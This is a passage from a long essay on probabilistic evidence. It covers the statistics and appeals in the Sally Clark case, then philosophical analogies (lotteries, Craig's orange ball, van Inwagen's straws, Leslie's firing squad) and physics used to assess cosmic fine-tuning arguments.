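| Dawid, 2002 | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 8.4 billion | 115 to 1 | 4% |
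| Hill | about 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | about 10 to 1 | 33% |
| Joyce | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 217,000 | 2.2 to 1 | 70% |
| Sesardic | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 81,000 | about 1 to 25 | 99% |

Sesardic is right that Dawid's 4% is too low. Dawid's count of seven killings left out 17 suspicious deaths that officials had not yet classified, most of which would normally end up as homicides. Squaring the murder rate is also much harder to defend than squaring the SIDS rate, because if Christopher's death was an undetected murder, Harry went home to the person who had committed it.

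But Sesardic's 99% depends heavily on the 1 in 10 chance of a second killing, and he admits that nobody can collect the statistics that would settle that figure. With Hill's 0.0078 in place of the 1 in 10, and a fourfold risk of a second SIDS death, Sesardic's other figures give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of SIDS before the medical evidence and a 71% probability of murder after it.

The ratio of 5 is a guess too. Sesardic thinks it should be higher, because the prosecution's list included a healed rib fracture and bleeding around the spine, which are unusual in SIDS. However, much of that list depended on what Williams said he had seen. He had reported bleeding in Harry's retinas, but shortly before the trial a prosecution expert accepted that this was almost certainly an error in preparing the slides.

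Some direct evidence comes from a later study of the programme that advised the Clarks after Christopher's death, which supports parents who have lost a baby. The programme registered 6,608 babies between 2000 and 2015, and 29 of them died suddenly, about ten times the national rate. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Examining recurrent SUDI in families* lists 15 of these deaths as unexplained, 6 as accidental asphyxia, 4 as medical and 4 as homicide. Known homicides were about one in seven of the deaths, though some of the unexplained deaths may also have been homicides.

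### The test results from Harry's body

The comparison between SIDS and murder left out other possibilities. One baby might have died naturally and the other not, or both might have died of an identifiable illness. At the trial, most of the doctors thought that Harry's death did not look like SIDS, and nobody offered evidence of an illness. The Court of Appeal observed that the absence of a natural explanation pointed towards an unnatural death. This was an eliminative inference, and the alternatives it eliminated did not include infection.

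Williams had taken samples from Harry's body the day after his death. The laboratory found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common and often harmless bacterium, in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. A consultant microbiologist told Williams that it probably had not contributed to the death. Williams did not mention the results to the lawyers or the other doctors, even when the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry. He later said that he reported only results relevant to the cause of death. The judges said this was tantamount to saying "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it".

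The results came to light after the first appeal, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the court. James Morris, a pathologist, testified that an overwhelming staphylococcal infection was the most likely cause of death. The fluid contained a lot of protein and white blood cells of a kind that indicates inflammation, so Morris argued that Harry's body had begun to fight the bacteria before he died. Dr Klein, an infectious disease specialist called by the prosecution, replied that he had never seen a case like it. Harry had seemed well shortly before he collapsed, and Klein would have suspected a contaminated sample. But he accepted that an unusual reaction to the bacterium's toxins was possible.

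The judges found the two men equally impressive and did not choose between them. They had to decide only whether the new evidence might reasonably have changed the jury's verdict, and since it might, they quashed the conviction for Harry's murder in January 2003. They also quashed the conviction for Christopher's murder, because they doubted that a jury could have been sure about his death without the evidence about Harry's. The prosecution did not ask for a retrial, partly because the further tests that might have settled the question were no longer possible. The judges added that the statistical evidence would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if the lawyers had argued it fully.

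A third explanation can weaken the case for murder without being the most probable one. If the odds of murder against SIDS were 5 to 3, as in Dawid's illustration, and infection was half as probable as murder given all the evidence, the probability of murder would fall from 63% to 48%. To decide how probable infection was, the court would have had to judge between Morris and Klein, which it could not do with confidence.

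### What the Royal Statistical Society advised

The Royal Statistical Society published its criticism in October 2001, while Clark was still in prison. It said that jurors should weigh the probability of the deaths under each explanation, and that only qualified statisticians should present statistical evidence. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) repeated this to the minister responsible for the courts and noted that two murders might well be even less likely than two cot deaths. Sesardic replied that the statisticians had gone outside their field by declaring independence of the deaths implausible, a question for paediatricians. That is a fair complaint about their confidence, but it does not affect their advice to compare the two explanations.

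In January 2004 the Court of Appeal gave its judgment in *R v Cannings* (2004), the case of another mother convicted of killing her babies. Community Care reported that, under the ruling, courts should not convict on expert evidence alone when the experts disagree and the science is unsettled. The attorney general ordered a review of 258 convictions.

Most of the guidance available in 2026 is in handbooks, which do not bind judges. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and the Law* describes four guides for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, written by a group the Society formed after the Clark case. The Bar Council's *Statistics and the law* adds a guide for advocates and another on statistics in legal proceedings, produced with the Royal Society. In 2022 the Royal Statistical Society addressed cases in which doctors and nurses come under suspicion because unusually many of their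 patients have died. Its *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases* urges everyone involved in such trials to consult professional statisticians and to call only suitably qualified experts.

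## The lottery, the coloured ball and the firing squad

The statisticians who criticised Sally Clark's conviction could look up how many babies die of each cause. Nobody has such records for universes, so philosophers who argue about the physical constants reason from invented cases. These cases concern fine-tuning for life, the claim that life is possible only if certain constants or initial conditions lie in a narrow range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* points out that the name does not imply a tuner. Whether the range is narrow is a question for physicists. Philosophers use the invented cases to ask whether a universe within a narrow range should make anyone suspicious.

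### Four stories about improbable luck

In Fallacy Files' *The Lottery Fallacy*, a charity sells a million raffle tickets and Lucky Larry wins. Loser Louie, who bought a thousand tickets, complains to the press that Larry must have cheated, because the odds against him were a million to one. But one ticket had to win, and Louie could have made the same complaint about any winner. On this view, people who argue from the physical constants to a creator repeat Louie's mistake, because the constants had to have some values and every possible set of values was equally improbable.

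William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher who defends the argument for design, thinks the lottery analogy addresses the wrong question. In Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 17)* (2023), he imagines billions of white ping-pong balls mixed with a single orange one. One ball rolls down a chute at random, and your captors will shoot you unless it is orange. Every ball has the same tiny chance of coming out, but the one that does is overwhelmingly likely to be white. If it is orange, Craig says, you should suspect that someone fixed the draw. He concludes that we need to explain why a life-permitting universe exists, not why this particular universe does.

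Craig bases the proportion of white balls on an illustration by the physicist John Barrow. In it, one dot represents our universe and the others represent universes with slightly different constants, coloured red if they permit life and black if they don't. Craig expects a few red dots among a great many black ones.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen tells a similar story about straws, which Bostrom (2002) quotes at length in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, all of different lengths. Unless you draw the shortest, your captors will kill you so quickly that you never find out you lost. You draw, and find you are alive and holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks you could reasonably conclude only that an unknown benefactor had rigged the draw. He rejects the reply that the shortest straw was no less likely than the 256,057th-shortest, and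 that the only difference is that you would not have been around to remark on drawing that one. He calls this kind of reasoning "one of the most annoyingly obtuse arguments in the history of philosophy".

The firing squad example comes from John Leslie's *Universes* (1989). A prisoner faces a firing squad and finds that all the marksmen have missed. He could not have observed any other outcome, but Leslie thinks he would still be right to wonder whether they meant to miss. Craig's version has a hundred trained marksmen at point-blank range.

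The three lethal stories all have organisers, which the universe may lack. The listener already believes that the people who ran the ball draw, the straws and the execution could have interfered and might have wanted to. The plain lottery has organisers too, but we have no idea which winner they would prefer.

### When an improbable event is surprising

All four stories involve very low probabilities, so something else must explain why only some of them arouse suspicion. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a start on explaining this in the 1920s. He wrote that if a penny landed heads a thousand times in a row, we would stop believing it was fair, even though a fair penny is as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

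Paul Horwich turned this into a test in 1982. Let E be the event, C the circumstances that we thought made it improbable, and K some other view of the circumstances. Bostrom sets out Horwich's conditions for E to be surprising:

- the probability of E is close to 0;
- C is much less probable given E than it was before;
- E is very probable if K is true;
- K was improbable at the start, but not too improbable.

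Roger White, following Horwich, holds that an improbable event is surprising when some hypothesis that is not wildly improbable makes it much more probable. He compares a person who wins a lottery with a billion tickets to one who wins three lotteries in a row, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both outcomes have a probability of 1 in a billion, but only the three wins make us suspect cheating.

For the winner of the billion-ticket lottery, as for the stranger who won the ten-million-ticket draw, the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose instead that the same thousand people enter all three of the smaller lotteries. The probability that our winner would win all three by chance is 1 in a billion. If a cheat fixed all three for one friend, who could be any of the thousand, the probability is 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio in favour of cheating is therefore a million. If people fix one such series in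 100,000, the odds are about 10 to 1 that this one was fixed. We can reach that conclusion without knowing anything about the winner, because most fixers would have the same person win all three, which seldom happens by luck.

White's other example is a monkey at a keyboard. Suppose it types "Give me a banana!", which has 17 characters, on a keyboard with 50 equally likely keys. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 7.6 × 10²⁸. Even if only one such monkey in a million has a hidden trainer, and only one trainer in a million would choose this sentence, a trainer is still about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ times more likely than chance to be the explanation. Any particular string of 17 meaningless characters is just as improbable by chance, but we have no reason to think a trainer would choose that string over any other.

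George Schlesinger objected that an event can be surprising even when we have no tidy explanation for it. In his example, a tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each, and the three houses turn out to be the only buildings that a certain man owned. Schlesinger held that this surprises us partly because nobody can suggest why a tornado would do it. The example shows that Horwich did not capture everything people mean by "surprising". But it gives no reason to doubt that the tornado struck at random, unless we start to consider, say, that the owner knocked the houses down himself for the insurance. An inference from improbability to design depends on whether the event should change our minds about chance.

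Leslie and van Inwagen hold views close to Horwich's. Leslie says that a fact especially needs explaining when we can glimpse a tidy explanation for it. Manson (1998) argues in *Why cosmic fine-tuning needs to be explained* that fine-tuning meets this condition, because a designer outside the universe would be a tidy explanation.

Bostrom shows that the appeal to surprise adds little to the argument here. A universe that contained nothing except radiation in one particular pattern would be as improbable as ours, and if some hypothesis made that pattern very probable, Horwich's test would class it as surprising too. To treat the two universes differently, one has to show that a reasonable hypothesis favours life over that pattern. Someone who can show this already has the likelihoods and can put them straight into Bayes's theorem, while calling life surprising without showing it is circular.

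### What a rigger would want

The orange ball is a good place to see how much depends on the rival hypothesis. Let the container hold N balls, one of them orange. A fair draw gives orange a probability of 1/N. Let q be the probability that a rigger insists on orange, and suppose that otherwise he might want any ball equally. Rigging then gives orange a probability of q + (1 − q)/N, and the likelihood ratio of rigging to a fair draw is

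qN + (1 − q)

With a billion balls, the ratio is a billion when q is 1 and falls to 1 when q is 0. The last column of the table assumes that one draw in a million is rigged.

| What the rigger wants | Probability of orange if rigged | Likelihood ratio, rigged to fair | Odds of rigging after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, for certain | 1 | 1 billion | about 1,000 to 1 |
| Orange one time in 1,000, otherwise any ball | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million | about even |
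| Any ball, with equal probability | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1 to 999,999 |
| A white ball, for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chance hypothesis and the improbability of the orange ball are the same in every row, and only the rigger's wishes vary. As with the insider who won the lottery, the inference depends on what we know about the people who might have cheated. In Craig's story we assume this knowledge without noticing, because most people have friends who want them to stay alive but don't care which white ball comes out. We also have to ask what a designer of the universe would want, since such a designer may or may not want life.

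Craig gives a different reason for suspicion, that white was overwhelmingly more probable than orange. He gave the same reason in Reasonable Faith's *The Illusion of Design* (2020), answering a blogger who had compared the universe to the winner of a Powerball jackpot, for which a single ticket has a chance of about 1 in 292 million. But suppose someone writes a different number on each white ball, and number 417 comes out. Drawing some other ball was more probable by the same margin, yet nobody would suspect anything unless they knew of someone who wanted number 417. The proportion of white balls gives the low probability of drawing orange by chance, but the probability of drawing orange if someone rigged the draw has to be established in some other way.

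For anyone who still doesn't see the point, Craig suggests that the captors require an orange ball five times in a row. He says that if the odds against one orange ball are long enough, the four extra draws make no material difference. But they add a new reason for suspicion, which is repetition. Five orange balls in five fair draws, with the ball returned each time, have a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁵. A rigger who always releases the same ball, but might have picked any ball, would produce that result with probability 1 in a billion. The ratio is 10³⁶ in favour of rigging, and it would be the same if number 417 had come out five times, whatever its colour. We are suspicious for the same reason when one person wins three lotteries. We can observe only one universe, which corresponds to a single draw, so the five-draw example makes the case for design look stronger than it is.

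The ratio for the straws is smaller, at most 1,048,576, because there are fewer of them. If one such draw in a million has a secret benefactor, drawing the shortest straw makes the odds of a benefactor about even. If one in a billion does, the odds are still about 950 to 1 against a benefactor. Van Inwagen is right that "some straw had to come up" is a bad answer, but his conclusion also requires that a benefactor was not too improbable to begin with.

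### The case for the plain lottery

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought fine-tuning should not impress anyone. He wrote that any complex outcome of history results from a long chain of improbable events, but "something has to happen". If the laws had been a little different, we would have had another universe, and it would have been just as improbable. This is a sound reply to anyone who argues from improbability alone, but not to someone who offers a rival hypothesis that makes life more probable than chance does.

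Wong (2009), in *The cosmic lottery*, defends the lottery analogy against Craig's kind of reply. Wong agrees that few possible universes permit life, but argues that other possible universes have rare features of their own, so being life-permitting does not make a universe stand out. In the ball analogy, the container holds a great many balls of different rare colours, rather than one orange ball among identical white ones. Orange is just one of these rare colours, and it was quite likely that some rare colour would come out.

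Wong's argument defeats the claim that rarity makes life special. If each of the billion balls has its own colour, a rare colour is certain to come out, and we can infer nothing from drawing one. But when the ball is orange, the likelihood ratio for a rigger who wants orange over a fair draw is still a billion, because repainting the other balls does not change the probability of orange. To show that a life-permitting universe needs no explanation, Wong would also have to show that no reasonable hypothesis favours life over the other rare features. A supporter of design will say that a designer would care about life and not about patterns of radiation, but that is a claim about the designer's aims, and the proportions of different kinds of universe cannot support it.

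Carlson and Olsson (1998), in *Is our existence in need of further explanation?*, look for differences between the universe and van Inwagen's straws. Bostrom finds three in their paper. One is that survivors would believe in a benefactor only if they had not already thought a benefactor too improbable. Bostrom accepts this, and so should van Inwagen, since it follows from Bayes's theorem.

Carlson and Olsson also point out that we know roughly how intelligent life came about, whereas van Inwagen says nothing about what led your hand to the shortest straw. In their version, you drew that straw because you had drunk exactly two pints of Guinness the night before, and nobody would conclude that someone had made you drink them in order to save your life. The "surprise value" of an event, as they call it, does not pass to its causes. They argue that evolution explains the presence of rational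 beings, and that the features of the universe that allowed evolution need no further explanation.

Bostrom replies that the Guinness makes rigging hard to believe because nobody could have predicted its effects. He imagines straws scattered over a huge area, each at the end of its own railway track, with all the tracks starting from one station. We then know why you arrived at the shortest straw, but we may still wonder whether someone put you on the right track. That depends on whether a benefactor could have foreseen where the track led, and people who believe in a cosmic designer usually suppose that the designer could foresee a great deal. The same question arose over the London births, because Bernoulli's comparison with a die left open who, if anyone, had loaded it.

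Their remaining point is that you could have thought about the shortest straw and what it would mean before the draw, whereas nobody could have picked out life as a special outcome before the universe existed. Bostrom tests this by imagining an otherwise lifeless universe in which a simple machine draws one straw at random. A woman has lain unconscious in an incubator since the beginning of time, and she wakes only if the machine draws the shortest straw. She wakes and learns how the machine works. Bostrom thinks she may find the result surprising, although he admits the case is less clear than van Inwagen's.

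The woman's situation looks less puzzling if we ask what she could infer. If she doesn't know who built the machine or what the builder wanted, she is like the lottery winner whom nobody had reason to favour. If she learns that the builder wanted company, she has good evidence that the draw was not random. Either way, it does not matter that she could not have named the shortest straw beforehand. Investigators found Tipton's altered file years after the lottery draws it had rigged, and the delay did not weaken the evidence.

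Cory Juhl defends the plain lottery in another way, arguing that anything that depends on many separate facts, as life does, will depend sensitively on the constants. A pebble does too, yet nobody infers a designer from a pebble. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, answers with the example of a monkey that types all 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*. Random typing is as likely to produce the canto as any other sequence of that length, but the canto is far more probable if a human has interfered. Fumagalli adds that life, unlike a pebble, may be valuable.

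The value of life supports design only if it makes life more probable on some rival hypothesis. A designer who collected pebbles would make a universe with pebbles, but we ignore this possibility because we see no reason to expect such a designer. Juhl's comparison is useful because, to answer it, a defender of design must explain why a designer who wants life is more credible than one who wants pebbles.

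### Does any fact call for explanation?

Many writers on fine-tuning skip this comparison and say that some facts simply call for an explanation. Derek Parfit claimed that fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible initial conditions would have produced a universe complex enough for life, and concluded that something here "cries out to be explained". White later argued for the existence of God from the premise that our universe's being hospitable to life needs explanation. The opening chapter of Dan Baras's book on such arguments, *Introducing an idea*, collects examples ranging from Parfit's to that of an acquaintance who became religious on the grounds that certain events in his life could not have been coincidences. Baras warns readers at the start that they will end by giving up the idea that some facts call for explanation.

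Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, argues that ordinary probability explains every example that is supposed to show the need for such a principle. Suppose that a coin lands alternately heads and tails for a hundred tosses. Let C be the hypothesis that the coin and the tosses are ordinary, and E the sequence. After the tosses, C has a probability below one half exactly when

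P(C) / P(not C) < P(E | not C) / P(E | C)

An ordinary coin produces this alternating sequence with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. If we started with odds of a million to one that the coin was ordinary, we should now think it is more likely abnormal, as long as an abnormal coin would alternate with a probability above 7.9 × 10⁻²⁵. That is easy to believe, because physical mechanisms often produce simple patterns and people who interfere often produce patterns that mean something to us. We need not know what the mechanism is. If the sequence were irregular, we would have no reason to think that an abnormal coin would favour it.

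This explanation accounts for some cases that a rule about order would miss. If someone throws a stone and it wanders up, down and sideways at random, we want an explanation because the motion is so disorderly and we know how stones usually move. Baras concludes that whether a fact is striking depends on what we already know, and that we know from experience what to expect when something has interfered with dice, monkeys or stones.

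Nobody has any experience of how universes begin, which is a difficulty for fine-tuning arguments. The objection goes back to David Hume, and Baras presents it as a dilemma. If "striking" is shorthand for a probability judgement, defenders of design have to justify the probabilities, and calling the constants striking adds nothing. If it is a basic principle, the examples of coins and monkeys do not support it, because we can explain those examples without the principle.

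Defenders of design might fall back on a weaker principle, that it counts against a theory if a rival can explain something the theory cannot. Baras answers with the example of a die that lands 621626526626412 in fifteen tosses. An invisible being who is fond of that sequence might have controlled the die. This would explain the result, which a fair die would produce only about once in 470 billion attempts. The explanation still deserves almost no belief because, as with the bridge hand, we could invent an equally good one for every other sequence.

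Baras's paper *Calling for Explanation* (2020) also offers a way to keep the idea that some facts call for explanation. It develops Schlesinger's proposal that a fact calls for explanation when it belongs to an extraordinary type, meaning a type that was unlikely to occur at all. Most sequences of twenty throws of a die are jumbled, so an orderly one belongs to an extraordinary type. The problem is how to decide what counts as a type. If any set of outcomes counts, every improbable outcome belongs to an improbable type that contains only itself. Baras replies that we manage the same problem elsewhere. An insurer who estimates how long a healthy man of 51 will live must decide which other men to compare him with, and insurers do make useful estimates.

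The proposal supports no particular conclusion when applied to the cosmos. If the universe could have been any way we can imagine, life-permitting universes are an extraordinary type. But so are universes with a designer, since we can imagine countless universes without one, and Baras finds that every theory of the beginning ends in something equally extraordinary. A believer may answer that God exists necessarily, though Baras sees no reason to accept this, or that a single designer is a simpler starting point than a list of finely adjusted constants. The second answer is a claim about prior probabilities, and the dispute over a designer would have to be settled on those anyway. In *Calling for Explanation* (2022), Baras argues against treating the call for explanation as a fixed property of facts.

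Fumagalli still maintains that fine-tuning calls for explanation, by which he means that it is much more probable if something other than pure chance was responsible. "Something other than chance" covers designers, many universes and undiscovered physical laws, so, like the denial of a hypothesis in the debate over the best explanation, it gives the evidence no definite probability until someone says how much weight each possibility deserves. Fumagalli says that supporters need not supply exact figures, and that the probabilities express degrees of belief. Baras would probably ask what those beliefs are based on, since nobody has watched a universe begin.

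Bostrom gives one reason for seeking an explanation that avoids this problem. The best theories in physics contain about twenty constants whose values physicists can only measure. Other things being equal, a theory with fewer unexplained numbers is better, so physicists have good reason to look for one. This reason has nothing to do with life, since it would apply equally to twenty arbitrary constants that had no effect on life. A theory with a single constant could also be simple even if life depended on its exact value.

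### Could we have observed anything else?

Some people dismiss fine-tuning, arguing that we could only have found ourselves in a universe that permits life. Sober turned this into an argument about likelihoods. An observation selection effect is a limit on what we can observe, set by the conditions observers need to exist or, more generally, by how we gather evidence. Sober illustrates the general idea with a fishing net, an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington.

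Suppose someone nets ten fish from a lake, and all of them are more than ten inches long. If the net catches fish of every length equally well, this result is certain when every fish in the lake is that long and has a probability of 1 in 1,024 when only half are. The catch then favours the first hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. But if the holes in the net let shorter fish escape, all ten would be long under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

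Sober thinks our existence works like the net. Let R be the observation that the constants are right for life, and D the hypothesis that someone designed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober holds that we should add the selection effect to both D and its denial before comparing how probable each makes R. He states the effect as "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". This statement entails R, so both probabilities are 1 and R favours neither hypothesis.

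Leslie's prisoner is the standard counterexample. Suppose that one execution in 10,000 is a sham in which the marksmen mean to miss, and that when marksmen mean to kill, they all miss one time in a billion. If the prisoner survives the volley, the odds should be about 100,000 to 1 that the execution was a sham. But if he first reasons "I am alive to observe this, and if I am, they must have missed", his survival is certain under both hypotheses, and the odds stay at 1 to 9,999. A journalist watching from the wall has no such restriction and reaches 100,000 to 1. It would be absurd if the journalist could explain this reasoning to the prisoner and the prisoner still had to disagree.

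Craig says the mistake is to confuse two claims. The prisoner should not be surprised that he doesn't observe himself dead, since nobody could. But he should be very surprised to observe that he is alive, because he was extremely likely to observe nothing.

Jonathan Weisberg's repair removes the first half of Sober's statement. He argues that the selection effect is only the conditional "if we exist, the constants must be right". For the prisoner, this becomes "if I observe anything, the marksmen must have missed". That was true before anyone fired, whether the marksmen meant to kill or to miss, so adding it to both hypotheses leaves the probability of his survival at 1 in a billion if they meant to kill and 1 if they meant to miss.

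Matthew Kotzen proposes treating the facts about how we came to observe something as part of the evidence. We then ask how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that the constants are right for life and that we are here to observe them. This gives sensible results for both the net and the squad. An angler who keeps fishing until he has ten fish will end up with ten fish whatever the lake is like, so he learns nothing from the catch about the shorter fish. The prisoner was not guaranteed to observe anything, so the fact that he does favours the sham execution by a billion to 1.

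The universe resembles the firing squad in this respect if there is only one universe and it might have had no observers. Weisberg and Kotzen therefore remove Sober's objection but do not supply the likelihood of design. The prisoner knows that marksmen sometimes miss on purpose and can guess why. If he had no idea whether the shooters would rather hit or miss, or even whether they were people, he could infer much less about their intentions from his survival.

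He could also estimate his chances before the squad fired, whereas nobody could estimate the universe's chances before it existed. Bradley Monton and others respond by imagining a reasoner who does not yet know that the constants permit life, and asking how probable that reasoner would think it is that they do. As Monton notes, such a reasoner would have to be unaware of being alive. The device is awkward, but the woman in the incubator is nearly an example, because after waking she can still work out how probable it was that the machine would draw the shortest straw.

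John Roberts and White avoid this problem by treating a different fact as the new evidence. We have always known that life exists, but physicists discovered that the laws allow life only if their constants fall within a narrow range. White argues that this discovery favours design even for someone who already knew that life exists. Fumagalli defends the same view and quotes Sober as accepting by 2019 that selection effects do not undermine the observation that the range is narrow.

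Suppose, in Craig's story, that you have drawn an orange ball and believe that half the balls in the container are orange. Your survival favours a draw rigged to save you over chance by only 2 to 1. Then someone opens the container and finds that only one ball in a billion was orange. The ratio rises to a billion to 1, even though you already knew that you were alive.

The calculation assumes that a rigger would have been as likely as an honest host to use that container. White makes the corresponding assumption about the universe, that strict laws are not in themselves evidence against design. But a rigger who could choose the balls might have put in more orange ones. If riggers were a million times less likely than honest hosts to use a container with a single orange ball, the ratio would fall from a billion to 1,000. Weisberg doubts that the discovery adds anything to the evidence already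 provided by the existence of life. To answer him, White has to say how likely a designer would be to choose laws that make life so hard to achieve.

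## The constants of physics: can chance and necessity be ruled out?

In Craig's analogy, somebody filled the container that holds the orange ball and opened the chute it leaves through. Before treating the universe in the same way, we need to know which of its features could have been different, how far they could change before life became impossible, and how probable each change was. Physicists have worked out a good deal about how far the constants could change, but nobody has measured the probabilities, and it isn't obvious what such a probability would mean.

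### What a constant is

A constant of physics is a number that physicists have to measure because their theory does not supply it. De Vuyst (2020), in *A Natural Introduction to Fine-Tuning*, contrasts these free parameters with derived constants. The acceleration of a falling stone, for example, follows from Newton's law of gravity and the mass and radius of the Earth. The value of some constants also depends on the units. The reduced Planck constant is about 10⁻³⁴ in joule-seconds and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ in electronvolt-seconds, so it makes no sense to ask why the number is so small. But a proton is 1,836.15 times as heavy as an electron in any units, and no known theory explains why.

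The Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, has 26 free parameters. Most of them hardly matter to life. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, reduces the list to seven: the masses of the electron and the two lightest quarks, and the strengths of the four forces. Cosmology adds others, including the cosmological constant and Q, the size of the density ripples that grew into galaxies (about 1 part in 100,000).

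Adams points out that physicists use "fine-tuning" for two different situations. In one, a change of a few per cent in a constant would have large effects, as many writers have claimed for the strong force. In the other, a constant such as the cosmological constant, the standard example, is enormously smaller than physicists expect from theory, even if it could be many times larger without harm.

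### The energy of empty space

The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space. Einstein added it to his theory of gravity in 1917 and later dropped it. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and a small positive cosmological constant is the leading explanation. Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy of empty space does not, so it eventually dominates and speeds up the expansion.

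Its small value is hard to understand because, in quantum theory, every kind of particle should contribute to the energy of empty space. Physicists can add up these contributions as far as the Planck scale, the energy at which they expect current theories to break down because gravity needs a quantum treatment. The total is about 10¹¹² in the units Adams uses, which is 122 orders of magnitude larger than the observed value of about 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate is rough, and stopping at the energies of known particles cuts the mismatch to about 54 orders of magnitude. General relativity also allows empty space an energy of its own, which might cancel the quantum contributions almost perfectly, but nobody knows why it would.

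In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the constant could be before galaxies failed to form. Gravity can gather matter into galaxies only while matter is dense enough to resist the expansion. Weinberg took galaxies to have formed by a redshift of 4.5, when distances in the universe were 5.5 times smaller than today and matter was therefore 5.5³, or about 166, times denser. *Cosmology and Gravitation* (2015) gives the limit as

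ρ_Λ < (π²/3) × ρ_M × (1 + z)³

where ρ_Λ is the energy density of empty space, ρ_M is the present density of matter and z is the redshift at which galaxies form. With z = 4.5, the energy of empty space could be about 550 times the density of matter. It is already a little over twice that density, so it could have been roughly 200 times larger than it is. Astronomers have since found galaxies at redshifts of up to about 10, and this raises the limit to about 4,000 times the density of matter.

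The limit is less sharp than the formula suggests. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, modelled universes with cosmological constants up to 100,000 times ours. They found that the share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars peaks at about 27%, for constants between a hundredth of our value and our value. It drops below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times ours. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* argues that the sound part of Weinberg's argument follows from the existence of galaxies, whether or not anyone lives in them.

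### The strong force

The strong force holds nuclei together against the electrical repulsion between protons. If it were 4 to 6% weaker, depending on the model of the nucleus, a proton and a neutron would no longer bind to form deuterium, which the Sun needs to make helium in the usual way. If it were 6 to 17% stronger, two protons could bind to each other, and many writers have assumed that stars would then burn out disastrously fast.

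Later calculations contradict both fears. According to Adams, stars in which protons bind in pairs would have core temperatures of about 1 million degrees instead of 15 million, and their lifetimes would be only somewhat shorter. Stars without stable deuterium could also shine for a long time and make heavier elements by other routes. Adams requires only that carbon nuclei hold together and that nuclear reactions stay broadly like ours, which allows the strong force to be anywhere from a quarter of its actual strength to 100 times as strong. The upper figure is probably too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2009 calculation by MacDonald and Mullan in which a force more than about 50% stronger burns almost all the hydrogen in the early universe, leaving almost none for water.

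The narrowest limits come from the way stars make carbon. Two helium nuclei join to make beryllium, which falls apart almost at once unless a third helium nucleus hits it. This third collision would produce carbon far too rarely if carbon did not have an energy level, the Hoyle state, very close to the combined energy of the three helium nuclei. Fred Hoyle predicted this level in the 1950s from the abundance of carbon. The reaction rate depends exponentially on the gap between the two energies. *Fundamental constants* (2024) describes an earlier calculation in which changing the strong force by more than 0.5% reduced the carbon or oxygen that stars make by a factor of 30 to 1,000.

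Meißner, Metsch and Meyer (2025), in *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life*, report that the gap could shift by about 300,000 electronvolts either way in stars with few heavy elements, and by half as much in stars like the Sun. Both are more than older studies allowed. The corresponding tolerance in the masses of the light quarks is between 0.4% and 5%, and most of that spread reflects uncertainty about forces between nucleons. *Fine-tunings in radiative α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (2026) notes that little is known about the fine-tuning of the next reaction, in which carbon captures another helium nucleus and becomes oxygen.

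Meißner and colleagues also report a much tighter limit from the first minutes after the Big Bang. To match the amount of deuterium that astronomers measure, the Higgs expectation value, which gives particles their masses, would have to be between 0.02% and 0.07% lower than it actually is. This range excludes the actual value, so the calculation does not quite reproduce our own universe. A universe with a different amount of deuterium might be just as habitable, so the limit is a test of nuclear physics, and it would be a mistake to count it as a condition for life.

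### The dispute over the ranges

The physicist Victor Stenger thought much of the evidence for fine-tuning was an illusion. He argued that the form of the laws of physics follows from the weak requirement that they look the same from every point of view. Luke Barnes, an astrophysicist who defends fine-tuning, replied that Stenger had confused this requirement with particular symmetries that our laws happen to have. General relativity and the Standard Model both have coherent alternatives.

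Stenger also complained that physicists vary one constant at a time, even though a change in one might make up for a change in another. Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, denies that the literature was ever like this. But the complaint seems partly justified for the cosmological constant. Weinberg's limit on it grows with the cube of Q, because larger ripples collapse into galaxies sooner. Adams calculates that Q could rise a thousandfold without making the universe uninhabitable, which would multiply the limit by a billion. A higher ratio of matter to light could raise it by up to another factor of a trillion. At most, the constant could be about 4 × 10²² times its actual value, though Adams allows that such a universe might have few habitable planets.

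A cosmological constant 4 × 10²² times the actual value would still be about 100 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale. Varying several constants together can therefore greatly widen the life-permitting range and still leave it a small share of the range that theory might lead us to expect. For the strong force, by contrast, Adams's work removes most of the apparent fine-tuning. Landsman (2015), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, would set aside the cosmological constant, along with other very large numbers, because he thinks that larger claims of fine-tuning tend to rest on riskier arguments. Defenders of fine-tuning therefore rely most on the cosmological constant, the example for which the theoretical expectation is least secure.

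### In what sense are the values improbable?

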